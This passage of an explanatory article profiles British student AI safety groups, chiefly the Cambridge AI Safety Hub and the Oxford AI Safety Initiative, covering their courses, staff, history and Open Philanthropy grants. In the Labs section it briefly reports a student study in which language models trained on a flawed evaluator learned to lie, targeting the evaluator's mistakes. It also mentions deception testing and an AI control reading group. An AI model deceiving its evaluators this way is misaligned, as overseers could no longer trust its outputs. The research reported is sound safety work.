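# Student AI safety groups at Oxford, Cambridge and other British universities

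## What are Britain's student AI safety groups?

Student AI safety groups are university societies and small organisations that introduce people to the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, train them to work on those dangers and help them find a first research project or job. There are groups at Oxford, Cambridge and several other British universities, including Durham, Edinburgh, Bristol, Nottingham and Cardiff. The two largest are the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) and the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). Organisers call their work field-building, meaning that they try to increase the number and skill of people in the field and leave most of the research to others.

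"AI safety" can cover anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to the loss of human control over machines, but these groups mostly use it to mean the more severe risks. OAISI says on its *About Us* page that its main focus is "catastrophic risks posed by advanced AI systems", and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub describes the field as the problem of keeping AI from failing catastrophically as it grows more powerful and complex. One worry is that people could lose control of a system that pursues aims its developers never intended, and another is that somebody could use a capable system to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. AI Safety Cardiff University, a student society, promises its members sessions on why powerful AI might be hard to control, as well as on biosecurity and AI law. Bias and privacy get less attention, and some campuses have a separate AI ethics club for them.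 Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. OAISI writes that such risk "may be the defining issue of our time", and it points doubters to published objections and replies.

The work divides into technical research and governance. Technical researchers study and modify AI systems. Louis Thomson, a member of OAISI's committee, has tested language models for deception. In a typical test, a researcher gives a model a task that it could finish more easily by lying, then records how often it lies. Governance researchers study the laws, institutions and company practices around AI. James Lester, an economist who has served as OAISI's president, works on incentive problems and "market failures". For example, a company that delays a product to test it bears the full cost of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of a lower risk of disaster, so companies left to themselves will probably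 test too little.

### Introductory fellowships, skills courses and mentored research

Newcomers usually start with an introductory fellowship, which is a short reading course. A fellow at Oxford or Cambridge is normally a senior member of a college, but here the word means a student on the course. These fellowships derive from AGI Safety Fundamentals, a syllabus that the researcher Richard Ngo wrote in January 2021. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work.) Participants in Ngo's course spent about two and a half hours a week on readings and exercises, then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six with a facilitator. They needed no background in computing. The training organisation BlueDot Impact now offers courses developed from the syllabus, and many groups borrow from them.

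*AI safety university organizing* pools what organisers from 13 university groups had learned, drawn from several rounds of discussion. The organisers thought the BlueDot material was a strong base and, with little confidence, that an introductory course should last around seven weeks. They were more confident that participants should do the reading during the session, because many people skim or skip it at home, and that proposal passed by nine votes to two. These are practitioners' opinions that nobody tested in a trial. British groups vary the format. Durham AI Safety Initiative's *Our Programs* describes seminars that consist of a presentation with long breaks for questions, on subjects such as how researchers measure what a model can do, or what the Chinese company DeepSeek means for US-China relations. BAISC's *University of Bristol's Student-Run AI Safety Group* lists a core reading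 group and separate technical and policy ones.

Skills courses are for people who already know the arguments and want to act on them. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) runs a six-week "AI Safety Fast-Track", according to its entry in the students' union directory. In the version described on its *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* page, participants first attend introductory workshops and complete assignments, and only those whose work is satisfactory go on to the in-depth workshops. Programming bootcamps are more demanding. ARENA, a machine-learning course for AI safety in London, takes four to five weeks of full-time work, and OAISI compresses part of it into a two-week course called ARBOx. *AI safety university organizing* reports that organisers disagreed about whether student groups should run bootcamps. The main worry was low retention, along with the need for teachers who can debug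 other people's code. Those who favoured bootcamps preferred a few long, intense sessions to short weekly ones.

In mentored research, a participant does a project under someone experienced. CAISH runs a part-time programme, MARS, and a separate Cambridge organisation, ERA, runs a full-time paid fellowship. Most student groups do not try to run their own research programmes. The organisers of the 13 groups reported at most mixed success with in-house projects and generally agreed on sending members to outside programmes such as SPAR, MARS or MATS. OAISI similarly recommends MARS, SPAR and FIG to people who know the basics. CAISH is therefore unusual among student groups in running a programme to which other groups send their members.

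### One student's year

Organisers at Oxford and Cambridge have to fit everything around three teaching terms of about eight weeks each. Michaelmas runs from October to early December. The next term, from January to March, is called Hilary at Oxford and Lent at Cambridge, and the summer term, from late April to June, is called Trinity at Oxford and Easter at Cambridge. Breaks of five or six weeks separate the terms, and the Long Vacation lasts from the end of the summer term until October.

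A second-year computer science student at Cambridge who has heard about AI risk only on podcasts might start in October by signing up for a social through Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *CAISH Start-of-Term Social RSVP* form. At the group's address on Sidney Street, she would learn what is on that term, and she could then apply for an introductory course. If the course lasts seven weeks, the organisers have about one week of term to advertise it, choose participants and sort them into groups, so they have to do most of the preparation in September. On the standard timetable, she would have done roughly 28 hours of reading and discussion by December.

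In Lent she takes the six-week Fast-Track. If she is a strong programmer, she might instead apply for a *Cambridge AI Safety Research Assistantship (CASRA)*, a paid post working eight hours a week for a term with AI safety professionals in Cambridge. CAISH expected to offer fewer than ten. Exams take up most of her Easter Term, so she manages little beyond a paper discussion and a social. She also has to apply for summer research around then, as the deadline for CAISH's 2026 programme was 3 May. In July she spends a week in Cambridge with her mentor and project team, then does eight to ten weeks of part-time remote research, which she can combine with a job. She returns for Michaelmas with a draft paper and perhaps leads a discussion group for the next intake.

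At Oxford, OAISI's term-time programme has included Monday dinners where researchers discuss new technical work, and Thursday project sessions from 5pm to 9pm in the computer science department, with pizza and project ideas for anyone who needs one. For students who discover AI safety just as the summer vacation begins, OAISI offers introductions to researchers and informal guidance so they can start quickly in the autumn term.

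Few people will follow the whole path. Organisers report that many people drop out of introductory courses, and places become scarcer at each later step. Others join partway through, since CAISH's Fast Track also takes working professionals and academics, some from London.

### Effective altruism, and the move away from it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape largely in Oxford around 2010. Its supporters give to global health charities, campaign against factory farming, or work to prevent disasters that could end civilisation or permanently damage it. Advanced AI became one of the most prominent potential causes of such a disaster. The movement spread through universities, where local groups offer courses such as the eight-week introductory fellowship described in EA Warwick's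 *Reading Groups*, which has weekly readings and small discussions. AI safety groups adopted this format and often drew their members from EA. Lester, for example, became concerned about extreme AI risks through the EA community in 2022.

One reason for setting up separate groups was the name. A computer science student who sees a poster for "effective altruism" has no reason to connect it with machine learning. An American organiser argued in *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* that a narrower focus also appeals to people with expertise, and that graduate students and professors had engaged far more with AI safety groups than with EA ones. This was an impression not backed by figures, and *AI safety university organizing* later described graduate students as hard to attract even for AI safety groups. It also raised concerns that students curious about AI stay away because of EA, and that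 EA's reputation harms groups associated with it. That reputation had suffered badly in November 2022 with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors.

AI safety groups have some reasons to stay close to EA groups. The two often share organisers, and people who care about doing the most good may be more willing to do the unglamorous work of running a society. The organisers of the 13 groups did not settle whether to distance themselves actively from EA, but they voted nine to three and a half against joint socials and suggested occasional shared events as a compromise. In *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be*, an adviser to EA organisers wrote that both kinds of group could plausibly be very valuable and admitted being confused about the choice.

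Funders have since made the separation more formal. In July 2025 Kairos, an American non-profit that supports university groups, combined its funding and mentoring for organisers in one programme. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* limits the programme to groups that focus on AI safety or policy and directs EA groups to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Some campuses still mix EA and AI safety. At Warwick, the EA group runs a seven-week AI safety discussion course with Warwick AI, a general society for students who want to learn about and use AI.

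### How many groups there are, and what form they take

In 2022 there were more than 80 effective altruism (EA) university groups in the world. About 16 university groups had substantial AI safety activities, and by November there were closer to 30. Most of the 16 were EA groups that had added an AI safety course. Five of the 16 were British, at Oxford, Cambridge, Warwick, Imperial College and the London School of Economics, and only Oxford's had AI safety in its name.

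*AI safety university organizing* later put the worldwide number at about 70. More recent figures measure slightly different things. In autumn 2025 Kairos was supporting 65 organisers at 51 universities in 11 countries, but this excludes groups it didn't support. Kairos (2026) reported more than 100 organisers a semester, but several may work on the same campus. AI Safety Seeding Initiative's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* covered only the United States, where it found groups at 37 of the top 100 universities in 2026.

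*In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory, is the nearest thing to a worldwide list for 2026. Its 30 March edition has roughly 70 entries that are recognisably university groups and are not classed as inactive. The true number is higher, since the directory omits Bristol, Nottingham and Cardiff. It rates Oxford, Cambridge and Durham "very active" and Edinburgh "active". Its inactive entries include Safe AI London and an older Oxford reading group.

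The groups also differ greatly in how they are organised. A registered student society belongs to its university's students' union, which typically gives it rooms and a place at the freshers' fair if it follows the union's rules. Nottingham's group is registered and has faculty advisers, according to its co-founder Rhodes Brandon. By contrast, organisers at the University of British Columbia in Canada recall in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that they declined official status to avoid the red tape, then struggled constantly to find rooms.

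A volunteer committee is a set of students who run a group in their spare time, whether or not a union recognises it. OAISI has a student president and committee, as well as a programme manager. A staffed non-profit employs people to do the organising, as CAISH does. *Join Cambridge AI Safety Hub's Leadership* (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2025) advertised for a programme manager and gave CAISH's home as Meridian, a local non-profit. Staff can plan a summer programme while students sit examinations, and they need not leave when a year group graduates. This is an advantage because the 13 groups' organisers named succession as a significant problem. A group can belong to more than one category. CAISH, for example, has paid staff and also appears in the Cambridge students' union directory.

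Smaller groups are harder to classify. AI Safety Hub Edinburgh's *About Us* page presents a community that serves the surrounding area as well as the city. Durham AI Safety Initiative is a student-led group within the students' union, and NAISI's *Nottingham's Student-Run AI Safety Group* page names one organiser for its technical stream and one for governance. Three students at St Andrews founded a hub as well, as Ramillon, in *AI Safety Hub Launched in St Andrews*, reported, but it is missing from the 2026 directory and its present state is unclear. The other main groups, by their own descriptions, look like this:

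| University | Group | Form | Main activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Cambridge AI Safety Hub | Staffed, within a non-profit | Courses, Fast-Track, MARS research programme, paper discussions |
| Oxford | OAISI | Independent; student committee and programme manager | Technical and governance programmes, reading groups, project evenings, ARBOx |
| Durham | Durham AI Safety Initiative | Students' union group | Introductory seminars, reading groups, speakers, workshops |
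| Edinburgh | AI Safety Hub Edinburgh | Community hub | Skills training, discussion |
| Nottingham | NAISI | Students' union society with faculty advisers | Technical and governance fellowships |
| Bristol | BAISC | Student-run group | Core, technical and policy reading groups |
| Cardiff | AI Safety Cardiff University | Students' union society | Talks, discussions, socials, pointers to outside fellowships and jobs |
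| Warwick | EA Warwick and Warwick AI | EA group and general AI society | Joint seven-week discussion course |

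## Who runs the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, and who pays for it?

Meridian employs the staff of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) and gives them an office. The known grants to Meridian and CAISH come from one American grant-maker, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. Although the students' union lists CAISH, CAISH has filled its top posts by advertising salaried jobs.

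### From Effective Altruism Cambridge to Meridian

In 2020 Cambridge's one regular AI safety activity was a discussion group whose members read a paper and then met to talk about it. Some knew a good deal of machine learning and others knew none, so newcomers tended not to come back. Richard Ngo wrote the AGI Safety Fundamentals syllabus in response, and Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) built an online course around it. Ngo (2021), in *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, wrote that Dewi Erwan was running the course and that the latest round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators, from all over the world. For the next round, EA Cambridge offered facilitators $1,000 each for two to three hours a week over eight weeks.

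The course team left in 2022 to found BlueDot Impact. BlueDot announced that its founders were the team mainly responsible for running the earlier rounds, and that they wanted an organisation that worked only on courses. BlueDot traces its history to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021, and dates its first AI safety course to 2022, with 400 participants. That leaves out the rounds that EA Cambridge ran in 2021. BlueDot moved to London in 2023 and made San Francisco its headquarters in 2026. It says it has trained more than 10,000 people and raised $71 million.

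CAISH began in September 2022, according to *Cambridge AI Safety Hub is looking for full or part time* (Erlebach, 2023). Hannah Erlebach was its only full-time organiser until summer 2023. In its first year CAISH ran introductory reading groups based on the AI Safety Fundamentals syllabus, two machine-learning bootcamps and a programme of supervised group research.

BlueDot and CAISH therefore started in the same year and had roots in the same Cambridge circle. It is less clear who decided to start CAISH, or whether EA Cambridge formally created it. CAISH's members could use an office that EA Cambridge also used. Open Philanthropy gave Cambridge Effective Altruism £21,200 for "Cambridge AI Safety Labs", which was to pair students with experienced supervisors for several weeks. This may be the research programme Erlebach described, since the two sound very similar.

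"Meridian" was at first just the name of that office, a co-working and meeting space in the centre of town. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*, an undated page, lists Robert Harling as director of the Meridian Office, alongside an undergraduate president and a community manager. The founders of the company behind the group incorporated it as Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC on 30 September 2021, according to *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* from Companies House, the British register of companies. Harling became a director in June 2023, and the company took the office's name on 8 May 2024, becoming Meridian Impact CIC. The change fits the wider move away from the EA label, although the old name had also become too narrow for an office with many kinds of tenant.

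EA Cambridge still exists as a group, although Meridian describes itself as "formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge". According to Meridian's events calendar for autumn 2025, EA Cambridge hosted a kick-off social for its Michaelmas fellowships and weekly co-working sessions at the Meridian office, while CAISH held separate weekly socials.

### The company and its office

CIC stands for community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit a community. A CIC must satisfy a regulator that its activities do so and publish a report on them every year. An "asset lock" prevents it from passing its money or property to private owners, and if it closes, anything left over normally goes to a charity or another CIC. A CIC is not a charity and does not get a charity's tax reliefs, but it has lighter rules to follow and can pay its directors more easily.

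Meridian Impact is a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders, and its members promise to contribute a small sum if it fails. Its directors are legally responsible for the company, and so for the employment of CAISH's staff. CorpSignals' *Meridian Impact Cic*, a summary of company filings from about June 2026, reports six directors and ten employees. Three of the directors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Richard Moulange and Glen Webster, had joined in May. The company also has one "person with significant control", which usually means someone who holds more than a quarter of the votes or can appoint and remove most of the board.

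CAISH probably accounts for only a few of the ten employees, because Meridian also does a lot of other work. Around the start of 2025, its office had 30 standing desks and more than 100 members, including students, researchers, think-tank staff and visitors. Many worked on AI safety, and others on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare or the causes of scientific and economic progress. A grant from Open Philanthropy made membership free. Meridian's *Visiting Researcher* programme also offers people working on AI safety and governance a stay of three to twelve months, with a workspace and help managing their research.

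The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) can be hard to distinguish from Meridian in practice. When CAISH advertised for a programme manager in July 2025, the duties included helping to run both MARS and the visiting researcher scheme, and advising on where "talent, money, and time" should go as Meridian grew.

### Staff and leaders

The Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) had two full-time staff in early 2025 and wanted a third. In the application form, *CAISH Full-Time Leadership* (2025), the organisers wrote that with two people they had built "one of the UK's most active AI safety talent pipelines", but they gave no figures to support this. The recruit would join the leadership team, probably as a co-director or deputy director, and work 40 hours a week for about £45,000 to £56,000 a year. CAISH could sponsor a visa.

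The initial contract was to run from March to June according to Harrison (2025), a co-director who was recruiting for the post, or to August according to the application form. According to both, there was a strong likelihood of staying for another academic year. In July, CAISH advertised a programme manager's job at £50,000 to £56,000 pro rata, on a contract of six to twelve months that it intended to renew if the work went well. It is unclear whether this was an extra post or a replacement for somebody who was leaving.

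CAISH has changed leaders often. Erlebach stepped down in 2023, and Harrison had been in the job for only about six months by February 2025. Another co-director, Sambhav Maheshwari, ran MARS before moving to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank (IAPS, *Sambhav Maheshwari*).

Justin Dollman appears to be the hub's most recent publicly named leader, having signed *Summer research fellowship for computer science students* (Dollman, 2026) as co-director in April 2026. The job title implies at least one other director, but it is uncertain who that is, or whether Dollman still holds the post in December 2026.

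### The grants

Open Philanthropy has published grants to CAISH, to Meridian and to the fellowship organisation ERA:

| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Effective Altruism | £21,200 | Probably 2022 or early 2023 | Cambridge AI Safety Labs |
| CAISH | £164,884 | Probably 2023 or 2024 | Events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, salaries |
| ERA | £809,000 | January 2024 | Summer research fellowship |
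| Meridian | £717,807 over three years | September 2024, revised that December | Events, programmes, fellowships, retreats, office, salaries |

The dates with "probably" are rough estimates based on the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used to convert each grant into dollars. It converted CAISH's £164,884 to about $209,765, or $1.27 to the pound, a rate that occurred at several points between mid-2023 and early 2025.

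Good Ventures' *Meridian* (2024) gives a slightly smaller figure for the Meridian grant, £704,607, and dates the award to September 2024. Open Philanthropy revised the amount in December 2024, which explains the £13,200 difference.

The £164,884 grant would cover about 2.5 to 3.1 people for a year at the salaries CAISH advertised in early 2025, which ranged from £45,000 to £56,000. Each person would cost roughly £53,000 to £66,000 once national insurance and pension contributions are included. Since April 2025, British employers have paid national insurance at 15% on earnings above £5,000 a year, and CAISH's July advertisement offered a 4% pension contribution.

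The grant also had to pay for CAISH's events, retreats and programmes. Paying two staff for a year would have left roughly £33,000 to £59,000 for these, while paying three would have left almost nothing, or a shortfall. Open Philanthropy did not state how long the money was meant to last, but a hub with three full-time staff would need a grant of at least this size every year.

Meridian's grant is £239,269 a year. At CAISH's rates, that would employ about four people and leave little or nothing for rent. Meridian had ten employees in 2026, so it almost certainly has other income. Its accounts are further evidence of this. CorpSignals lists its current assets (cash, plus money due within a year) as £2,985,523, more than three times the CAISH and Meridian grants combined. Some of this may be money that Meridian holds for particular projects, and the figure doesn't subtract what Meridian owes.

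The source of the rest is unclear. No later grant from Coefficient Giving to CAISH or Meridian appears to be public, but there could still be one, as grant-makers often publish awards months late or not at all. If Meridian's three-year grant began when Open Philanthropy awarded it, it will run out around September 2027.

### How far is CAISH a student group?

CAISH puts on socials and introductory courses in term time, as a student society would, but it has never described itself as only for students. Its union directory entry refers to "students, researchers, and professionals", and CAISH's *Mission* says that some members are full-time researchers at Cambridge.

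It also recruits well beyond the university, so Cambridge undergraduates compete for places on MARS with applicants from other universities and countries. Harrison described its audience as both Cambridge students and "global talent". In April 2026, Dollman invited computer science students at the University of Florida to apply to MARS. Oxford's Mathematical Institute passed on a similar invitation to its students, in which CAISH said it planned to hold the programme's in-person week in Oxford that July.

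The leaders don't have to be Cambridge students either. Harrison is a Canadian who had moved to Britain, and Maheshwari earned his degrees at Claremont McKenna College in California. Applicants for the programme manager's job had to pass an interview and a work test, whereas a student society would normally hold an election. CAISH's student members may have some formal rights under the union's rules, though it is not publicly clear what they are. Legal authority over the staff rests with Meridian's directors.

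On balance, CAISH is better described as a small professional organisation that serves students and others. A volunteer committee at Durham or Nottingham that runs one reading group is doing a different job with far less money, so it would be unfair to judge it by CAISH's output.

### Paid staff and a single funder

CAISH's record gives only modest support to the usual argument for paying organisers, which is that it provides continuity. CAISH has had at least four leaders since 2022, and the contracts it advertised in 2025 ran for between a few months and a year, no longer than the year that student presidents often serve.

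Meridian may do more for continuity than the individual staff do. When Erlebach decided to leave in 2023, CAISH had no other full-time organiser and had to find "another person, or group of people" to take over by September. By 2025 a newcomer would join an existing team whose employer and office stayed the same when a director left.

The case for paid staff seems stronger given the size of the programmes. CAISH planned more than 20 research projects for MARS in 2026, with mentors from AI companies, think tanks and universities. Somebody has to recruit the mentors, read the applications and deal with projects that stall. But Cambridge is also an unusually easy place to run such programmes. Erlebach mentioned its high concentration of AI safety researchers, and David Krueger's laboratory in particular, so it is hard to know how much of CAISH's growth is due to the staff and how much to the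 location.

Harrison also argues that an organiser can often influence the field more than an individual researcher can. For example, the organiser helps decide which researchers become mentors, and so what newcomers learn to work on. Harrison valued the freedom of the job too, and wrote that staff had almost no constraints and could run whatever programme they thought would do the most good.

Both points could worry a student. If most of CAISH's undergraduate members wanted fewer technical projects and more on AI law, they would have to persuade the staff, who answer to Meridian, whereas members of a society with an elected committee could vote for people who agreed with them. Cambridge students are not known to have complained about this arrangement. Those who disliked CAISH's choices could start their own society, though they would find it hard to match the hub's budget.

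CAISH and its neighbours also rely on a single funder. Open Philanthropy has supported almost every part of this small scene, including EA Cambridge's activities, CAISH's salaries, Meridian's office and its free membership. Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024) shows that the £809,000 for ERA followed earlier support in January 2023. The four grants in the table add up to about £1.7 million. If the funder changed its priorities, CAISH could not easily turn to its neighbours for help, because they would probably be short of money too. EA organisations learned of this risk when FTX collapsed, two months after CAISH began.

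In 2023 Erlebach told people who wanted to run CAISH to apply for Open Philanthropy's University Organiser Fellowship, which would pay their salary, and to email a member of Open Philanthropy's staff if they could not meet the deadline. So the funder had at least a veto over who would lead the hub full-time. Its influence was less direct in 2025, because Meridian was the employer and CAISH's own team interviewed candidates for programme manager.

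There is no public evidence that Open Philanthropy has told CAISH what to teach or which mentors to choose. But organisers who know that one grant-maker will decide on their next contract have a reason to favour the kind of work it likes, and they may do so without noticing.

A students' union probably wouldn't pay for even one of these salaries, and if an AI company paid, people would reasonably ask whether CAISH could still criticise that company. Having several donors would be safer than relying on one, and Meridian's accounts don't rule out that it already has several. If the grants stopped, volunteers could probably keep the reading groups and socials going, but they would struggle to run MARS at its present size.

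## How did Oxford's student group come about, and how is it run?

The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) grew out of the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society (OxAI), a student society for people with any kind of interest in AI. Students started a safety group within OxAI in January 2022, and OxAI's safety and governance team left in summer 2024 to form OAISI. OAISI is closer to an ordinary student society than the Cambridge AI Safety Hub (CAISH) is. Students lead it, it seems to have only one paid organiser, and its only known grants pay for space in a shared office.

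### A safety group inside an AI society

The first group was called OxAI Safety Hub. Its founders described their early months in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, a post from September 2022. They wrote that they had founded the group "in January", which must mean January 2022. They wanted more and better technical people to pursue careers in AI safety research, and they chose to launch under the AI society instead of an effective altruism (EA) group.

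They thought this choice had worked well. By advertising to people interested in AI, they reached a much larger technical audience than earlier organisers had reached by advertising to people interested in EA or longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. They also found it "surprisingly easy" to interest people in AI safety without appealing to either. They gave no figures for the earlier publicity, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the AI society's name rather than more energetic organising. FTX did not collapse until that November, so the bad press EA received afterwards cannot have been the motive.

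The founders acknowledged that this choice had a drawback, since people who attend because they are interested in AI are self-selected and have a narrower range of views. They said they were working on this.

The group offered talks first, then a course, then research. About 70 people came to the first talk in a series on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Attendance at the nine talks ranged from 24 to 73. The group's own surveys found that on average 69% of the audience had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). The founders thought much of the value came from the friendly socials after the talks, where people tended to stay on.

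About 60 people were taking the AGI Safety Fundamentals course at one point in 2022, and the founders later counted 65 sign-ups in 11 groups. Of these, 57% had a STEM background, so the course drew a less technical audience than the talks did. The founders did not report how many people finished the course, but they did report that at least two participants in that summer's MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp run by the American non-profit Redwood Research, had never come across AI safety or EA before attending the Oxford events. Two is a small number, but these cases are better evidence than the sign-ups because both people went from knowing nothing about the field to training for it within months.

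The last step was a programme of research projects, which the founders called Labs. A team of students did the work and an experienced researcher supervised them for about an hour a week. If the field is short of mentors, as many organisers believe, this arrangement gives more students a first project while taking little of each mentor's time.

The organisers put Labs after the course because students who had spent weeks reading about AI risk were more likely to care about it. Many machine-learning students want research experience, whatever the subject, and the organisers worried about training people who mainly wanted to make AI more powerful. An organiser elsewhere suggested that a course of technical papers and coding assignments could filter students in the same way and prepare them better for research. An Oxford organiser with the username Wilkin1234 wrote that the projects had been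 great for students "later in the pipeline" and could also help less confident students realise that they had something to contribute.

The students also had help from full-time staff who had already graduated, and Open Philanthropy gave Catherine Brewer £10,540 to support the group. It converted the grant at about $1.10 to the pound, which suggests a date around autumn 2022, when the pound was unusually weak. The money came from Open Philanthropy's programme for "growing and empowering the EA community", although the group left EA out of its publicity.

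### What the founders withdrew, and what became of Labs

The founders later added a note to their post saying that they "no longer endorse everything" in it and that their objectives and thinking had changed significantly. They did not explain which parts they no longer endorsed. They also made private a longer document of detailed reflections and recommendations.

The best clue is a footnote in which they said they were reconsidering their original objective of getting more and better technical people into AI safety careers. They may have come to think that the number of people mattered less, or that the group should not limit itself to technical people. OAISI now also supports governance work, which fits the second explanation, but different students set up OAISI and may have had their own reasons. The founders do not dispute the turnout figures in their note. Their advice to other groups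 is less reliable, because outsiders can't tell which parts they would still give.

Labs almost certainly led to LASR Labs, a research programme in London, through an organisation called the AI Safety Hub. This was separate from the OxAI Safety Hub, but the two were close, and the Oxford founders came to use an AI Safety Hub email address. Julia Karbing directed the AI Safety Hub, which offered to help people set up AI safety groups at other universities. Open Philanthropy gave it two grants totalling $203,959 for its initial costs and for contractors. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs* describes a further grant of £37,359 for a programme that would match students with mentors.

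*Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* (2023) reports that the programme's teams of three to five people each spent 12 weeks on a project, part-time or full-time, under a more senior researcher. The organisers could not afford to pay the teams. Each of the five teams wrote a paper, and three had papers accepted at academic workshops by the time the organisers reported the results.

Louis Thomson, later a member of OAISI's committee, was on a team that studied deception in language models by training them with rewards from an evaluator that made systematic mistakes. The models learned to lie. The larger ones learned to aim their lies at the cases the evaluator got wrong, and needed fewer of these mistakes to learn from. When tested, the models did not always accept their own false statements as true, so the team called the behaviour deception rather than simply error.

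*LASR Labs Spring 2025 applications are open* says that LASR Labs was "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs". There seems to be no equally plain statement that the AI Safety Hub took over Labs from the Oxford students, but the shared name, the similar format and the email address make it very likely.

The programme began as the students' idea, but it has changed a great deal and most students would now find it difficult to take part. In spring 2025, LASR Labs offered participants £11,000 for 13 weeks of full-time work, and it mainly wanted people who hoped to join a technical AI safety team within a year. Its next round runs from 11 January to 9 April, according to *LASR Labs Winter 2027 applications are open*, so an Oxford undergraduate would have to miss a term to do it.

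### Leaving the AI society

The team that left in 2024 was called OxAI Safety and Governance. It was presumably a continuation of the OxAI Safety Hub, although there is no clear public account of what happened in between. OAISI's *Current members*, a committee list from 2024–25, lists two co-founders, Nick Marsh and Gracie Green. Marsh, a computer science and philosophy student, was on leave by the time of the list to work with the AI Futures Project, the group that produced the forecast *AI 2027*.

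OAISI says it exists because Oxford's AI safety community would benefit from an organisation devoted to AI safety research and education, and because many people at Oxford who could do such work have not yet encountered the field or are not working in it. Neither reason explains why the team could not have stayed where it was, and there is no public sign of a quarrel.

OAISI may be separate from the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society partly because a general AI society has other things to do. The society, which describes itself as the largest AI society in Britain, held the *Oxford Frontier AI Forum* with the university's business school in May 2026. The forum was a day of discussion for researchers, people from industry and institutional leaders. A safety team inside the society would have to share a name, publicity and perhaps a budget with people who had quite different interests.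 As a separate organisation, OAISI could apply for its own grants and choose its own priorities.

OAISI also gave up easy access to technical students who weren't looking for AI safety, which was why the 2022 founders had valued the AI society. It has to find those students itself, under a name that will mostly attract people who already know what AI safety is.

### Supporting researchers and introducing newcomers

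OAISI has two stated roles. The first is to support people in Oxford who already work on AI safety, by making them more productive and giving them more and better conversations and projects. The second is to introduce new people, mainly Oxford students, to the field and help them build their skills.

The clearest example of the first role is OAISI's Monday dinner for researchers, which it calls a technical roundtable. People have to apply to attend, and a newcomer would probably struggle to follow the discussion. OAISI has also run a reading group on AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it might be working against its users. The reading group filled up, and OAISI encouraged people to start other small groups.

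OAISI also supports some people from outside Oxford. It asks visiting researchers to get in touch, and it provided volunteers for the Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026, a free one-day event at the university's Examination Schools in May.

Much of the rest of the programme serves the second role. In October 2024 OAISI put on introductory talks by Orshi Dobe, Suryansh Mehta and Michael Aird. That term it also ran a Strategy Fellowship about how the AI safety field should set its priorities. In early 2025 it provisionally replaced this with a broader introductory fellowship. ARBOx, the two-week bootcamp, is for people who can already program, and OAISI scheduled its fourth run for summer 2026 (*Apply for ARBOx4 deadline May 8th*, 2026).

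Anyone can book a one-to-one meeting with a committee member to talk about AI safety or how to get involved. A first-year student can ask basic questions in private, and a researcher new to Oxford can find out who else is working on a problem.

The other is the Thursday project evening in the computer science department, which OAISI later shortened by an hour. Arjun Khandelwal, who helped run the evenings as a first-year undergraduate, described them as a co-working group. Unlike Labs, the project evening does not promise a regular supervisor or require a finished paper. It is easy to keep going because the organisers don't have to recruit mentors, but a beginner whose experiment fails may have nobody experienced to ask.

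OAISI seems to have become less of an undergraduate organisation since it began. An early version of its *About* page singled out undergraduates as the community that would benefit most. OAISI has since removed that phrase and now calls itself "a community of students and researchers". It planned to resume the project evenings in autumn 2025 after a summer break, but it is unclear whether they and the roundtables are still running in autumn 2026.

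### The committee and the programme manager

OAISI listed five people on its executive committee for 2025–26, four of whom had also been involved the year before:

| Name | Role in 2025–26 | Discipline | Role in 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Lester | President | Economics (master's student) | Committee member |
| Juliana Eberschlag | Programme manager | Philosophy (graduate of Queen's University, Canada) | None listed |
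| Matthew Farrugia-Roberts | Committee member | Computer science (doctoral student) | Committee member |
| Louis Thomson | Committee member | Computer science and philosophy (recent master's graduate) | Committee member |
| Rohan Selva-Radov | Adviser | Philosophy, politics and economics (undergraduate) | President |

Only two of the five had a degree in computer science or were studying it, which suits a group that supports both technical and governance work. Farrugia-Roberts studies how goal-directed behaviour emerges in systems that learn by trial and error. As a fellow on the Cambridge programme ERA:AI, Lester looked at whether developers might cancel out some of a new safeguard's benefit by releasing a model more widely or with less care because it seems less dangerous.

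Lester spent a year on the committee before becoming president, and Selva-Radov stayed on as an adviser after stepping down. Handovers are a common problem for student groups, and this overlap should make them easier.

No committee list for 2026–27 appears to be public, but the membership has probably changed. Lester was in the first year of a two-year degree in 2024–25 and Selva-Radov was in the final year of a three-year degree in 2025–26, so both should have finished by summer 2026. Farrugia-Roberts, a doctoral student, is more likely to still be in Oxford. It is not clear who is president in December 2026, or whether Eberschlag is still programme manager.

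Eberschlag's post probably came out of a June 2025 advertisement for OAISI's "first employee". OAISI's *Operations Manager* advert listed the duties as handling daily operations and money, coordinating fellowships and events, and looking after publicity. Eberschlag has a different title but describes much the same work, covering operations, community building and programme design.

The advert was for a full-time programme manager who would "work closely with OAISI's leadership committee". At CAISH, by contrast, salaried directors are in charge. An Oxford student on the committee can therefore have more say over what the group does, while someone else books the rooms and keeps the accounts during exams. It is unclear how OAISI chooses its president or which organisation legally employs the programme manager.

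### Who funds OAISI

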